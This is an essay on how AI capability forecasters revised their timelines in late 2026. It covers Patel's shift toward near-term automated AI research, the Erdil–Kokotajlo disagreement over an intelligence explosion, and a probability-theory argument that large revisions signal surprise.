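Underprediction of AI capability and revenue had not ended by the autumn of 2026. Superforecasters were too cautious in 2022 about what AI would achieve by 2025, and later about AI companies' revenue in 2026. The experts on the LEAP panel were too cautious about FrontierMath in 2025. By August 2026, even the less cautious *AI 2027* team had come to expect too little help from AI in research, if METR's figures are right.

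### How forecasters moved in late 2026

Patel (2026) describes the most striking change of mind. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

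METR's findings at Anthropic were one reason. Patel also cited figures from the companies. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures measure how much work researchers hand to AI, so Narayanan's warning about delegation applies to them.

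Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking profound new questions. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians value new concepts, but an AI company mostly wants a training method that works, even if nobody can explain why. A system that persistently tries combinations of known ideas might therefore be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

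The analogy is reasonable, but testing ideas can take more resources in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a proof with little computing power, while finding out whether an idea improves a large model may take an expensive training run. A thousand bad ideas are therefore a much bigger problem for an AI laboratory than for a mathematician.

Patel still thinks current models are hard to put to work. On 24 November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said it was "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He believes models lack basic learning abilities, but he now expects AI research to be automated first, and the resulting systems to overcome those limits.

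In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They differ mainly over whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed supply of data, with each gain making the next one easier. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely in the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

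Even Erdil's date may have moved closer. Epoch AI previously described him as arguing for timelines of several decades, and his date of 2040 is 14 years away. However, the two statements may refer to different milestones.

### Why a new forecast is not a result

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks many of November's revisions were late corrections. He asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the company had already said about its own pace. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, and he worries that some people are now overreacting.

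Probability theory supports his question. A consistent forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing new evidence:

probability now = (chance of strong evidence × probability after it) + (chance of no such evidence × probability without it)

Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 20% chance and would raise this to 60% if METR found a large speed-up. If they think there is a 25% chance of that finding, they must be ready to lower their estimate to about 7% if METR doesn't find one, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 7% is about 20%. Someone who was already nearly sure what METR would find should hardly have changed their estimate when the result came out. A large revision therefore means the evidence surprised the forecaster, or they hadn't thought it through beforehand.

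The November revisions also relied on much of the same evidence. If METR's estimate for Anthropic turns out to be too high, many of them will be wrong for the same reason, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

Forecasters have revised their timelines in the wrong direction before. In August 2025, Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the very fast progress he had thought possible that year had not arrived. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was just over two. Six months later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about fourteen and a half hours, with a very wide margin of error. Anyone who had moved their forecasts later because of the summer's results then had reason to move them earlier again.

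Some results that could partly settle this question are due soon. AI Digest's second survey, which covers 2026, will show whether a similar crowd is still too cautious about revenue and too aggressive about public concern. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control a robot to fold laundry at roughly human speed. These forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of superintelligence.
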